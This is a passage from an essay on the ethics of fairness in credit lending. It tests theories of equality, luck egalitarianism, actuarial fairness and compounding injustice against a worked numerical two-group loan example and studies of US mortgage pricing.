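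Meta's critics found a fault in the design, and the same reply can be made about lending. A regulator can set a minimum approval rate for each group, which Mittelstadt and colleagues call levelling up. Or, as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes, it can require equality only where no group ends up worse off than it would be without the rule. Parfit's own view, that benefits matter more the worse off a person is, could support such rules without treating equality as good in itself.

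In the two-group example, a 90% minimum would leave group A alone and require 300 more loans in group B. This answers the levelling-down objection, but it costs $150,000 instead of $75,000. The risk of levelling down is a good reason not to demand equality between groups while letting the lender choose how to achieve it, but it doesn't justify refusing more loans to group B if somebody is willing to pay for them.

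### Should borrowers pay for their own risk?

If a loan is worth so much to people in the bottom band, perhaps they should cover its cost themselves. Insurers call this idea actuarial fairness. Under this principle, Landes explains in *How Fair Is Actuarial Fairness?*, each customer's premium should match their expected losses as closely as possible.

A lender breaks even when its earnings from borrowers who repay cover its losses from those who default. If p is the chance of repayment, the lender needs to earn (1 − p)/p × $4,000 from each borrower who repays. That is about $211 in the 95% band, $706 in the 85% band and $1,714 in the 70% band.

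The lender in the example earns $1,000 from everyone who repays instead of charging these prices. That is nearly five times what the safest borrowers' risk requires, and the lender turns away the bottom band without offering a higher price. Actuarial fairness is therefore a better defence of unequal prices than of unequal approval rates. Someone who believes in it should want the lender to offer the bottom band a loan at $1,714, provided that the higher charge doesn't cause more defaults. It may often do so, which is one reason lenders refuse people instead of charging them more.

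The principle that people should pay for their own risk is also less obvious than it sounds. Pantin (2025), in *Premium Justice*, points out that most markets have no such principle. Sellers often charge everyone the same price, and nobody thinks this is unjust to the customers who cost less to serve. In *Reasonable restrictions on underwriting*, the philosopher Joseph Heath rejects the main arguments that actuarially fair premiums are unjust. But Heath also thinks the usual defences of these premiums would give insurers far more freedom than most other businesses have, and supports only a limited right to price by risk.

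A libertarian can argue that people are entitled to the benefits of being low-risk whether or not they deserve them. Pantin finds this position consistent but unappealing, because the same principle would protect almost any inequality that arises from voluntary deals. Another defence is that people should pay for risks they choose to run, but this applies only to risks that borrowers control.

Pantin argues that risk-based prices are more equal. Suppose Charles and David are buying health insurance. Charles has a genetic disease and expects higher medical bills than David, and each would pay up to 25% more than his expected bills to avoid the uncertainty.

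| | Charles | David |
|---|---|---|
| Expected medical bills | $5,000 | $3,500 |
| Most he would pay for insurance | $6,250 | $4,375 |
| Gain if both pay $4,250 | $2,000 | $125 |
| Gain if each pays his expected bills | $1,250 | $875 |

A flat price gives Charles nearly all the benefit of the arrangement, and risk-based prices divide it more evenly. Pantin thinks neither party has a better claim to that benefit, since insurance works only if people pool their risks. Society may still owe Charles something for his bad luck, but not through the price of his insurance.

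Pantin acknowledges that the argument depends on riskier customers valuing the product more. That is natural for insurance, which is worth more to people who expect bigger bills, but it is less clear for loans. Suppose everyone in the two-group example would pay up to $2,000 in charges for a loan. If the lender approves everybody and charges each borrower $1,000, those who repay gain $1,000 each. At risk-based prices, they gain $1,789 in the top band, $1,294 in the middle and $286 at the bottom. Under this assumption, the flat price makes the gains more equal, and the lender still makes a profit. Riskier borrowers may value loans more because they have fewer alternatives, but someone would have to show that before applying Pantin's argument to lending.

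It is also hard to say what a person's own risk is. Because the lender cannot tell the people in a band apart, each person's "own" expected cost is the band's average. *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness* (Heras, Pradier and Teira, 2024) defines a fair price as one the two parties agree on when they are equally uncertain about the outcome. On that view, an applicant and a lender who both know only the band could fairly agree on a price for the whole band. Even a fair price would then pool some people's risk with other people's, and the idea that people should pay their own way doesn't determine how much pooling is too much.

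### Losing safe borrowers to rivals

Competition gives lenders a more practical reason to price by risk. Pantin describes how an insurer that can identify safer customers offers them lower prices and draws them away from its rivals. The rivals keep the riskier customers and have to raise their prices, so more of their customers leave.

The same thing could happen to a lender that adds the $100 fee while its rivals do not. If the 900 borrowers in the top band leave, the lender still has 600 borrowers in the middle band, who bring in $210,000 including the fee, and 300 in the bottom band, who cost it $150,000. Its expected profit drops from $825,000 to $60,000. If a rival attracts the middle band too, the lender can no longer afford the extra loans.

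Real markets seldom unravel this completely. Pantin notes that researchers rarely observe such spirals in insurance, partly because customers stay with their current company and partly because people who dislike risk would rather overpay for insurance than go without. The second reason does little to protect a lender, because a borrower who finds the same loan $100 cheaper elsewhere can switch and still have a loan. How far a lender can correct an inequality on its own therefore depends largely on how much its customers shop around.

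A rule that binds every lender would remove much of this problem, and so would an institution that rivals cannot undercut. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy American mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors against default, are an example of such an institution. Hurst, Keys and colleagues (2016) studied about 18 million of these loans from 2001 to 2009 in *Regional Redistribution through the US Mortgage Market*. Borrowers in areas with high recent default rates were more likely to default in future than borrowers elsewhere with the same credit scores and the same size of loan relative to the home's value, but they did not pay higher interest rates.

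Private investors did charge for local default risk. The researchers found that, between 2001 and 2006, interest rates on mortgages slightly too large for Fannie and Freddie to buy were about 0.31 percentage points higher where the recent default rate was 1 percentage point higher. For comparable Fannie and Freddie loans, the difference was 0.035 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. So ignorance about local risk does not explain the national rate.

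Borrowers in safer areas were therefore subsidising those in riskier ones. Hurst and colleagues estimate the direct transfers on loans made from 2007 to 2009 at $14.5 billion. A fuller model that includes effects on house prices and local incomes gives about $47 billion. In that model, the policy acts like a one-time tax of $1,000 per household in a region doing unusually well and a one-time subsidy of $900 per household in one doing unusually badly. The larger total depends on many assumptions about how households behave, but even the smaller one is substantial.

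This cross-subsidy could last because government backing let Fannie and Freddie borrow cheaply. Their mortgage rates were 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points lower than those on similar private loans, so private lenders could not easily win over borrowers in safe areas. Politics also protected it. In January 2008 Fannie and Freddie began requiring larger deposits where house prices were falling, but they dropped the requirement in May after protests from estate agents, builders and consumer groups. In 2012 their regulator proposed a fee in five states where foreclosure was slow, then postponed it indefinitely in 2014.

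Fannie and Freddie show that a country can pool real differences in credit risk on a large scale without destroying its mortgage market. They are weaker evidence that pooling is fair. Some of its defenders stood to profit from selling houses, and Hurst and colleagues find that it mattered most to middle-income households, since the poorest do not own homes. Fannie and Freddie also charged more for low credit scores and small deposits, so they pooled the risk of living in a struggling region but not the risk specific to each borrower.

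### Leaving redistribution to governments

If the aim is to help people who are badly off, a lender is poorly suited to it. A lender can help only those who apply to it, and the cost depends on who its other customers are. A lender whose applicants all come from group A has no gap to close and pays nothing, while one that serves both groups pays $150,000. A government can raise the money from everyone according to income and help people who will never apply for a loan.

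The government can also subsidize loans. In the example, $500 for every loan in the 70% band would let the lender break even on those loans. The lender would then have no reason to refuse anybody, so both groups would have a 100% approval rate. This would cost taxpayers $250,000 for 500 loans, and the lender would not need to know anyone's group.

*Algorithmic Fairness: A Tale of Two Approaches* (Gans, 2025) explains why many economists prefer targeted subsidies to rules about algorithms. Computer scientists, in Gans's account, usually build a fairness requirement into the predictions. Better data and models can remove gaps caused by errors, but forcing the predictions to be equal also hides real differences and makes the lender worse at finding good borrowers in the disadvantaged group. Gans compares such requirements to price controls, which economists generally consider a worse way to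 help people than targeted subsidies.

Gans would therefore keep the predictions as accurate as possible and put any concern for fairness into the decision. Ashesh Rambachan and colleagues developed the method, which assumes a planner with a fixed number of places to fill. The planner gives each group a weight, multiplies it by each candidate's expected outcome and picks the highest results. If group A has a weight of 1 and group B a weight of 1.14, a 70% chance of repayment in group B counts about the same as an 80% chance in group A. A planner using accurate predictions can always match the results of a constrained algorithm, and can often do better. The weight also shows how much the planner is prepared to give up for group B.

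This argument is about how to correct an inequality, so it doesn't support leaving the inequality alone. Gans believes that the economists' approach fits discrimination law better than constrained algorithms do, but a lower cutoff for group B is disparate treatment. American lenders could more easily use the part of the argument that favours accurate predictions and subsidies open to everyone.

However, Kyle Logue and Ronen Avraham, whose work Pantin discusses, argue that rules on insurers can sometimes redistribute more efficiently than taxes. To compensate people for a genetic disease, a government would have to find out who carries the gene and put a price on the harm. If insurers must ignore the gene, healthier customers automatically pay roughly the right compensation through their premiums. Logue and Avraham accept that the burden can fall unfairly on people who share a pool with many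 high-risk customers, much as it does on the customers of a lender that serves group B.

Legislatures may also refuse to pay. Pantin concedes that the case for regulating prices is strong when no other way to meet a basic need is politically possible, but otherwise worries that using private markets to get around a legislature is undemocratic. It is debatable whether a loan is a basic need, and the answer may differ between a first mortgage and a store card. Cash is not always a substitute for a loan. Dividing $150,000 among the 400 people refused in group B would give each $375, which will not buy what a $10,000 loan would. A lender acting alone can fairly say that its rivals would take its safest customers, but a regulator considering a rule for all lenders has less reason to wait for a tax or subsidy that the legislature has no plans to introduce.

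## Does it matter whether borrowers chose the things that make them risky?

Suppose two people apply for the same loan, and the lender estimates that each has a 70% chance of repaying. One lost a job when the local factory closed. The other earned a good salary for years and spent it all on holidays. A lender that considers only credit risk turns both away, but many people would find the first refusal harder to defend.

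Luck egalitarians hold that a just society corrects inequalities that come from unchosen circumstances and leaves alone those that come from people's own choices. To apply this theory to lending, someone has to work out how much of a person's credit risk comes from their circumstances and how much from their choices.

### Dworkin on luck

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin set out the most influential version, equality of resources, in 1981. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) quotes his description of a fair distribution as "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". People may end up richer because they save more or take better-paid work, but greater natural ability should not by itself make anyone richer.

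Dworkin also separated option luck, which is how a deliberate gamble turns out, from brute luck, which happens to people whatever they choose. In an essay for Boston Review, the economist John Roemer gives the example of a pedestrian hit at a crossing by a truck that ran a red light, who has bad brute luck, and a jaywalker who gets hit, who has bad option luck. Among borrowers, someone who misses payments because of a sudden illness has bad brute luck, while someone who borrowed to buy shares that crashed has bad option luck. Dworkin accepted that the difference is a matter of degree. Many defaults fall somewhere in between, such as that of a shopkeeper who took the risk of running a business and lost it in a recession.

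Dworkin's remedy for brute luck is based on an imaginary insurance market. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) explains how it works for disability. We ask how much insurance against blindness the average person would have bought if nobody knew who would be born blind. The state then collects the premiums from everyone and pays the benefits to blind people.

This advice is mainly for governments. Where such a scheme exists, a lender can keep judging applicants by credit risk, and the benefits will make some unlucky applicants safer borrowers. Without one, Dworkin's theory implies that society owes the sick borrower something, but it gives no special reason why the lender should pay.

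### Rawls on the worst-off

John Rawls also wrote mainly about institutions. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) asks which principles people would agree on if they did not know their own class, talents or wealth. Two of the principles he reaches bear on credit. Fair equality of opportunity means that people with the same talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever family they come from. The difference principle permits economic inequalities only if they benefit everyone, and the least advantaged in particular.

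Rawls meant these principles for what he called the basic structure of society, which includes the constitution and major economic arrangements such as competitive markets. They don't determine whom a single lender should approve, but a legislature could use them to write the rules for all lenders. Fair equality of opportunity would count against a credit system in which a talented person from a poor family could not get a business loan because their parents had no house to offer as security. The government might respond by guaranteeing such loans.

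Under the difference principle, the legislature would compare whole credit systems by how well the poorest people do under each. Risk-based lending might do well in that comparison if it keeps lenders solvent and ordinary loans cheap. The 30-point approval gap between groups A and B would not matter in itself.

Rawls suggests counting as worst-off anyone with no more income and wealth than a typical unskilled worker, so it also would not matter why the poorest people are poor. Arneson, in *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, finds this puzzling because income and wealth partly reflect voluntary choices. The applicant who spent everything on holidays would count as worst-off once he was poor enough. A luck egalitarian would object, but the legislature would not have to investigate anyone's past.

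### Roemer's method

Roemer proposes a way to separate choice from circumstance. Society first lists the circumstances it thinks people should not be held responsible for. It then divides the population into "types" of people with similar circumstances and ranks the people within each type by what they have done. Roemer uses this rank to measure effort and argues that policy should treat people at the same rank alike, whatever their type.

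Roemer's main example is smoking. Suppose that, among 60-year-olds, the median White female professor has smoked for 8 years and the median Black male steelworker for 30. Roemer counts the two as equally responsible because each has smoked longer than half the people in their own group. He concludes that if society pays for the professor's lung cancer treatment, it should also pay for the steelworker's.

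A small lending case works the same way. Suppose a lender has eight applicants, four whose parents owned a home and four whose parents rented. Only savings affect repayment, and society has decided that parents' wealth is a circumstance applicants didn't choose.

| Rank within type | Owners' children: savings | Chance of repaying | Renters' children: savings | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
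| 1st | $12,000 | 95% | $8,000 | 85% |
| 2nd | $10,000 | 90% | $4,000 | 75% |
| 3rd | $8,000 | 85% | $2,000 | 70% |
| 4th | $4,000 | 75% | $0 | 65% |

With the usual 80% cutoff and the same profits as before, the lender approves three owners' children and one renter's child, and expects to earn $1,750. Roemer's method requires it to make the same decision for borrowers who have the same rank within their type. If it still makes four loans, it approves the top two in each type and expects to earn $1,250. To avoid taking a loan away from anyone, it approves the top three in each type and expects to earn $1,000. The second option is closer to Roemer's aim of making opportunities equal at the highest possible level.

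Either way, the lender approves a renter's child with $4,000 in savings and refuses a homeowner's child with the same savings and the same chance of repaying. Someone who thinks lenders should treat equal risks equally will call this unfair. Roemer would answer that saving $4,000 was a greater achievement for the renter's child.

The answer depends on the list of circumstances. Suppose the renter's child with no savings has been supporting a disabled brother. Unless the list includes caring for relatives, the method counts her empty account as a lack of effort. Roemer (2023) acknowledges in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* that the method wrongly attributes the effects of unmeasured circumstances to effort. He recommends measuring as many circumstances as possible, but each one added multiplies the number of types. In one of his examples, five circumstances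 give 128 types, or about 8,000 people per type in a population of a million. A lender with 2,000 applicants would have about 16 per type, which is too few for the ranks to mean much.

Roemer lets each society decide which circumstances are beyond a person's control, and expects the United States to choose a shorter list than Sweden. He and Dworkin would disagree about someone who grew up without books and came to place little value on education. In Roemer's reading, Dworkin holds people responsible for preferences they identify with, however they acquired them, so this person has no claim to compensation for low earnings. Roemer would compensate him if society regards his upbringing as beyond his control. The two would disagree in the same way about someone whose parents never saved and who sees no point in saving.

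Roemer doesn't think every institution should equalize opportunity. He would license surgeons on merit alone, because patients immediately bear the consequences of a bad choice, but he would run early education entirely for the children's benefit. Lending seems to fall in between. A loan can open up opportunities, but other customers help cover the cost of defaults, and defaulting also hurts the borrower. When correcting inequality late does too much damage, Roemer recommends correcting it earlier, which for many borrowers would mean better schools and less childhood poverty.

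### Turning the theories into fairness measures

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) uses these theories to explain what the statistical measures of fairness assume. It divides a person's characteristics into those the person can fairly answer for and those that are morally arbitrary. It then compares the benefit the person actually gets with the benefit they should get based only on the characteristics they can answer for. The difference shows whether the decision favoured or harmed them, and by how much. Opportunity is equal when people who are alike in what they can answer for are equally likely to be favoured or harmed by any given amount, whatever their arbitrary characteristics.

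The paper defines "alike" in two ways. The Rawlsian version compares people with the same absolute level of effort, so it would pair the owner's child and the renter's child if each saved $8,000. The luck egalitarian version follows Roemer and compares people whose effort ranks the same within their own type, meaning among people with the same circumstances.

To get equalized odds, assume that people answer fully for whether they would repay. A would-be repayer then deserves a loan, so d is 1. If the lender approves them, a is also 1 and u is 0, and if the lender refuses them, u is −1. In the two-group example, would-be repayers in group B suffer that loss far more often than those in group A, so opportunity is unequal. Other assumptions produce other measures:

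| Fairness measure | What it assumes about applicants |
|---|---|
| Equal approval rates | All are equally deserving, whatever their risk |
| Equalized odds | They answer for whether they would actually repay |
| Predictive parity | They answer for their predicted risk, and the rest is luck |

Heidari and colleagues support the last assumption by pointing out that the law holds all drunk drivers accountable for the risk they create, though only a few crash. Similarly, two borrowers may take the same financial risk, and only one may then lose a job.

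On this account, the measures conflict because they rest on different moral assumptions. Heidari and colleagues argue that usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given setting, so there is no need to satisfy all the measures. This helps explain the conflict, but the assumptions are very crude. If repayment depends partly on thrift and partly on having a secure job, applicants are responsible for only some of their risk, and none of the three assumptions fits.

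Heidari and colleagues also propose a new measure, the average welfare of the worse-off group. They tested it with models that predicted crime in 1,994 American communities. A standard method that equalized prediction errors between mostly White communities and the rest left the disadvantaged group much worse off than their method did. They made up the formulas for each group's welfare, so the test shows only that equalizing errors can do harm, but not how often it does.

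The framework requires someone to first separate what people are responsible for from what they aren't. Heidari and colleagues leave this to experts and the people affected. It may not be possible even in principle, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* notes, a person's effort might be inseparable from their talent. For example, someone who is good with numbers may find budgeting easy, and we would probably call them careful. If someone gives up because they find bills confusing, it is hard to say how much of that is a lack of effort.

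### What a lender would have to ignore

Much of what predicts repayment is at least partly unchosen. People with secure, well-paid jobs are more likely to repay, but few people fully control their income or education. The same problem affects credit scores. Herrine, in *Credit Reporting's Vicious Cycles*, reports that payment history makes up 35% of a standard FICO score, current debts 30% and the length of the credit history 15%. Length depends heavily on age. Payment history seems to reflect choices more, but Herrine argues that most past trouble with debt can be traced to the wider forces behind economic inequality. A bad record can also lead to a worse one, because a lender that charges riskier borrowers more makes it harder for them to repay.

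Suppose society decides that everything separating the three bands in the two-group example is circumstance, and forbids the lender to use it. The lender can no longer tell the 2,000 applicants apart, and their average chance of repaying is 85.75%. It approves them all, which closes the gap but reduces its expected profit to $575,000, the same as with a 70% cutoff. If another 1,200 people with a 70% chance of repaying apply, the lender would expect to lose $25,000 by approving everyone. It therefore refuses everyone, including the 900 people who have a 95% chance of repaying.

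The objection is strong against rules that make lenders ignore every circumstance, but weaker against Roemer's method, which uses information about circumstances to compare people within types. A lender using his method would still have to pay for the extra defaults. And as the list of circumstances grows, fewer differences count as effort. Roemer thinks that everything a person does before an age of consent, perhaps 16, is circumstance, which would cover nearly everything a 19-year-old applying for a first loan has done.

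Sorting choices from circumstances can also be insulting. Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, objected that theories that do this require "demeaning and intrusive judgments" about people's capacity for responsibility. A loan officer might ask, for example, whether an applicant missed a payment because of a divorce or a shopping spree. Roemer replies that policymakers can study a small random sample of people and then set a rule that treats everyone alike. In credit, they might find that medical debts mostly reflect bad luck and tell lenders to ignore them for all applicants.

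### Choosing from a worse menu

The economist Marc Fleurbaey objects to the choice principle even where people do choose. He argues that they should bear the consequences only if they had comparable options. Suppose two people each face a $600 car repair. One has $5,000 in savings and pays for it. The other has $200 and needs the car for work, so she pays for the repair and misses a credit card payment. Her credit report records the missed payment as her doing, and in a sense it was, but the first person never had to choose between repairing the car and paying a credit card bill. Fleurbaey warns that people who overlook such differences may blame the "undeserving poor".

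A missed payment by a wealthy person is better evidence of their priorities than the same missed payment by someone with no savings. Most of the evidence a lender might use to identify bad choices depends on the borrower's circumstances in this way. The lender can still use it to predict repayment, but cannot assume that the resulting inequality is deserved.

Fleurbaey also thinks the principle is too harsh, because it gives luck egalitarians no principled objection when people who started with equal opportunities choose badly and end up in poverty, or even as the slaves of others. Another Boston Review essay replies that this is a caricature, because egalitarians can let people's choices affect what they are owed without letting those choices decide everything. That seems right, but it leaves open how much weight choice should have, which a lender or regulator would need to know.

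A possible compromise is to share the risk among those who take it. In an example from *Egalitarianism, option luck*, smokers who stay healthy pay taxes that support smokers who fall ill. People who borrow to open restaurants could pay into a fund for those whose restaurants fail. Dworkin objects that nobody would gamble if winners had to share their winnings with losers. The objection is less convincing for restaurants than for roulette, since the fund could cover part of the losses and still leave successful owners with a good living.

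### Fresh starts

In *Freedom with forgiveness* (2005), Fleurbaey goes further by defending a fresh start for people who later think they mismanaged their money. The obvious objection is that this unfairly taxes people who were always frugal to help spendthrifts who now regret their spending. Fleurbaey answers that being able to change one's mind is an important freedom. His later chapter *Fresh starts* (2015) distinguishes between regret caused by learning something and regret caused by a real change in what a person wants. For example, a 30-year-old may regret a loan taken out at 20 because they now realize they misunderstood it, or because they no longer care about the things it paid for.

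American borrowers already get a kind of fresh start, because credit bureaus must remove many old delinquencies from their reports after seven years. Suppose 500 people apply for the $10,000 loan, and all of them have paid on time for the past seven years. The 100 who defaulted before then each have a 76% chance of repaying, and the other 400 each have a 90% chance.

If the lender can see the old defaults, it refuses the 100 people who have them and expects to earn $200,000. If it can't, it sees 500 people with an average repayment chance of 87.2%, approves them all and expects to earn $180,000. It could recover the $20,000 by charging each borrower $40. The 400 with clean records would pay $16,000 of this, so they would subsidize the others. In return, 100 people get a loan they would otherwise have been refused, and 76 of them repay it.

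Luck egalitarians have reason to oppose the rule that removes most defaults from credit reports after seven years. *Fresh Starts for Poor Health Choices* (2016) notes that their theory accepts inequalities that reflect people's past choices, including choices they now regret. But the rule also helps people who defaulted through bad luck, and luck egalitarians should want to help them sooner. Because the unlucky, the regretful and the unrepentant all wait the same time, the rule is a crude version of Fleurbaey's proposal to give fresh starts to people who regret their choices, but it doesn't require borrowers to prove to a lender that they have changed.

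Fresh starts also weaken the incentive to avoid default. Fleurbaey concludes that forgiving policies still differ significantly from unforgiving ones, even when people can lie about their preferences. The best policy in his analysis also restricts what people can do early in life, for instance by making them save through social security taxes. A similar policy for credit would limit how much young adults can borrow. It would reduce their freedom now to give them more later, and people who value the freedom to change their minds could reasonably disagree about whether that is justified.

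### Having enough

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that equality is the wrong aim. On his view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the sufficiency view, justice requires that everyone have enough, even if some people have more than others, and priority should go only to people below a certain threshold.

In the two-group example, the lender refuses 400 people in group B and 100 in group A. For a believer in sufficiency, the approval gap is not a problem if these 500 people can live decently without the loan. If some of them need it to keep a home or get to work, they have a claim to help, which is equally strong in both groups. The lender would have no reason to equalize approval rates, but a government might have reason to make sure that everyone can get a basic loan or a substitute.

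This approach is easier to apply than Dworkin's or Roemer's because it doesn't require deciding whether people chose their circumstances. It also fits Fleurbaey's concern that people should have a minimum of decent options and be competent to choose among them. But someone has to decide how much is enough, and the answer could be different for a car loan and a mortgage. Under this view, inequalities above the threshold also don't matter. If lenders routinely refused to finance large businesses owned by group B, and the owners still lived comfortably, Frankfurt's principle would give them no ground for complaint. Most people would think the owners had one, especially if they were riskier only because of earlier discrimination.

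## Does it matter that past injustice made some borrowers riskier?

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that a lender has a moral reason to hesitate before refusing people who are riskier because of earlier discrimination, even though it has not misjudged them and did not commit the discrimination. Most discussion of past injustice concerns duties to make institutions fairer or to compensate victims. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) instead asks how somebody who did nothing wrong should treat a victim of injustice who applies for a loan, a job or an insurance policy.

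### Injustice that better data cannot remove

Injustice can make data wrong. Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on old performance reviews in which managers rated women lower than men for equally good work. The women's ratings are too low, so correcting them makes the model both fairer and more accurate.

Injustice can also make people worse off in ways that accurate data reflect, as when discrimination by employers leaves Black workers with lower incomes. Hellman expects the problem of inaccurate data to shrink as data collection improves, but expects this second problem to remain. The second problem also matters more for mortgages if measured differences in finances explain most of the Black–White gap in American mortgage denials.

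### Amy, Aliyah and Darnell

Hellman's first case is about life insurance. Amy's partner has abused her, so she is more likely than other women to die in the coming year. Leaving him does not remove the danger, because women who leave are at particular risk of being killed. An insurer that prices by risk alone charges her more, so the abuse also costs her money.

Hellman calls this compounding injustice. Someone compounds an injustice when they take the injustice, or its immediate result, as their reason for acting and thereby deepen the harm. The word "compound" fits in two senses, because the insurer mixes its own action with the abuser's and makes a bad situation worse.

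Making the effects of an injustice worse is not enough to compound it. Hellman gives the example of an entrepreneur who opens a business near a competitor that is struggling after a robbery. The new business makes the effects of the robbery worse, but the entrepreneur compounds the injustice only if the robbery, or the competitor's resulting weakness, was a reason for opening there.

In the second case, Aliyah went to a poor school because the state divided its money unjustly, and an employer turns her down because she lacks the skills it wants. The employer may neither know nor care about her school. Hellman thinks the employer still compounds the injustice, because Aliyah's lack of skills results directly from it and the employer chose to judge applicants by their skills. The employer is less responsible than the state, but it bears some responsibility for the further harm.

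In the third case, Darnell applies for a loan to buy a house. He earns less because employers have passed over him for having a name that sounds Black. The lender knows that deciding by income excludes many Black applicants, so it builds a model that uses credit history, health and marital status instead.

The change may not help Darnell. Low pay may have led him to miss payments, the stress of discrimination can damage health, and men with low pay are less likely to marry. Hellman sees similar problems with rent and utility payments, education and occupation, which lenders are more likely to use in practice.

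Using different predictors would not remove the difficulty. Suppose discrimination has lowered Darnell's chance of repaying from 85% to 75%. A model that estimates his chance correctly will put it at 75%, whatever data it uses. Data other than his income can help him only if his income makes him look riskier than he is, for instance because he has always managed well on low pay.

Hellman still wants lenders to look for better predictors, but thinks they must deliberately seek ones that work as well and exclude fewer people from disadvantaged groups. If that requirement makes a model much less accurate, Hellman takes this as a sign that using such data risks compounding a great deal of injustice.

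### How much weight should a lender give this?

Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice counts as a reason against an action. Other reasons can outweigh it. Suppose someone's partner is violent, partly because he was abused. Leaving would deepen the harm he has suffered, but Hellman thinks that is not a strong enough reason to stay. In Amy's case, Hellman thinks the insurer should not charge the higher price. She leaves the answer open for Aliyah and Darnell because it depends on the type of job or loan and the likely effects.

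Hellman accepts that the principle may help only people who fall slightly short of the usual standard. In the two-group example, the lender loses an average of $100 on a loan to someone with a 78% chance of repaying and $500 if the chance is 70%. If avoiding compounding injustice is worth $100 to the lender, it should use a 78% cutoff for victims of injustice, but this would change nothing because nobody in the example has a chance between 78% and 80%. A value of $500 would be just enough to justify lending to everyone in the bottom band whose risk comes from injustice.

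Hellman gives no way to choose between $100 and $500, so two lenders could sincerely accept the principle and make very different decisions. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to turn the principle into a rule. But it does clearly imply that if two models are equally profitable, the lender should use the one that relies less on the effects of injustice.

The principle also puts a burden on whoever happens to deal with the victim. Darnell's employers discriminated against him, but the lender would bear the loss on his loan. Hellman could reply that the lender is only choosing not to make things worse, not paying the employers' debt. That difference matters morally, but the loan costs the lender the same amount either way.

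Hellman thinks a law covering all insurers may be necessary, because an insurer acting alone may lose customers to rivals if it charges abuse victims the ordinary price. According to a 2015 article she cites, 42 American states had laws against at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence. A similar law for Darnell would be harder to write. An insurer can ignore a record of abuse and still set prices using other information, but a lender that ignored income would lose one of its main guides to whether people can afford to repay.

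### Does the lender have to know the cause?

A lender usually cannot tell whether Darnell earns little because of discrimination or for some other reason. Hellman replies that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason to avoid compounding an injustice is weaker when the injustice is less likely. If avoiding compounding is worth $100 when the lender is certain that discrimination is the cause, it might be worth $50 when the chance is one in two, which would give a cutoff of 79%. Hellman adds that public policy may require more certainty than an individual decision does.

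This is sensible for a single applicant but awkward for a lender with thousands. The easiest evidence for the lender to get that someone has suffered race discrimination is their race. Using it would be disparate treatment, and it would favour a Black applicant who had avoided discrimination over a White applicant whose employer had cheated him. Asking about each person's history instead would be slow and intrusive.

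It is also unclear how far the effects of an injustice extend. Darnell's low pay follows directly from discrimination. If he is unmarried because of his low pay, his marital status is a step further removed, though Hellman counts it as a direct effect. At some point the connection must become too weak to matter, but requiring effects to be "immediate" doesn't determine where that point is.

Hellman considers whether the principle should cover misfortune as well as injustice. Brett grew up in a family where crime was common, and his father and older brother are in prison. Many people would say that a parole board should not hold his family background against him, even if data show that people from such families reoffend more often. Yet perhaps nobody has wronged Brett. Hellman is more confident that the principle covers injustice but doesn't reject the wider view. On that view, a borrower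 who lost a job when a factory closed would have a claim like Darnell's, and the principle would come close to the idea that people should not suffer for circumstances they did not choose. The two would still differ, because Hellman also counts some choices as effects of injustice, such as Darnell's decision to attend a two-year college if discrimination led him to it.

### Eidelson's objection

The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson agrees that accurate predictions can be morally troubling but doubts that compounding injustice explains why. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), he asks whether anything is still wrong in Hellman's cases once other moral concerns are set aside.

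One such concern is that the insurer makes life harder for someone who is already badly off through no fault of her own. This concern would apply equally if Amy had a dangerous illness. Another concern is that the insurer uses the abuse itself to set a price, which can suggest that it finds the abuse tolerable. Eidelson thinks this explains much of our discomfort. But the second concern doesn't apply when the decision-maker uses a trait that would be just as relevant in a world without the injustice.

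Eidelson gives the example of a state that gives prisoners a personality test before deciding on early release. One prisoner does badly because childhood abuse made him more prone to violence. The state cares only about violence, and the test would be useful even if nobody had ever abused a child. According to Eidelson, the state owes this prisoner what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous.

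The same reasoning applies to Darnell. In a perfectly just society, people with higher incomes would still find it easier to repay, so lenders would still ask about income. A lender that refuses Darnell because of his income isn't holding past discrimination against him the way Amy's insurer holds her abuse against her. A closer parallel to Amy's case would be a lender that counts a default against a woman even though it knows an abusive partner took out the loan in her name.

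Hellman replied in the same journal in 2021. By Eidelson's account, Hellman maintains that compounding injustice is wrong in itself, whatever it expresses, and suggests that the two of them may have different intuitions. Eidelson answers that readers should consider both whether the general principle is plausible and how they react to particular cases.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen also thinks Hellman has identified the wrong duty. In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, he argues that a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off explains our intuitions better, perhaps together with a duty not to implicate ourselves in injustice.

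The two duties can lead to different decisions. A lender might refuse Darnell, whose income is high enough for the loan, because he recently moved from abroad and has no local credit record. The missing record has nothing to do with discrimination, so the lender doesn't compound an injustice. But Darnell is still unjustly worse off, and the refusal harms him further. Lippert-Rasmussen's duty therefore counts against the refusal, while Hellman's does not.

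Lippert-Rasmussen's duty seems easier to defend, because it is hard to see why Darnell's claim should depend on which of his disadvantages the lender noticed. But it isn't much easier to apply, since the lender would still need to know who is unjustly worse off and how much extra risk to accept for their sake. In a second paper, *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen adds that algorithms rarely conflict with some versions of Hellman's duty. Any version that covers only decisions based on the injustice itself would have little effect on ordinary credit scoring.

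### Patterned inequality

Eidelson himself is concerned with what he calls patterned inequality, which is inequality that follows a socially important trait such as race. He describes three ways it harms a society more than the same amount of inequality spread at random.

People start to use a visible trait to guess others' abilities or reliability. People who are judged badly expect to be turned away, so they have less reason to acquire the skills or records that would prove the guess wrong. Segregation adds to the damage because when lenders refuse many people in one neighbourhood, their relatives and neighbours also have fewer people to turn to for money, jobs or advice. When a group is stigmatised, other people also come to see its hardship as normal. Eidelson contrasts America's punitive response to crack cocaine in Black communities with its response to opioids in White ones.

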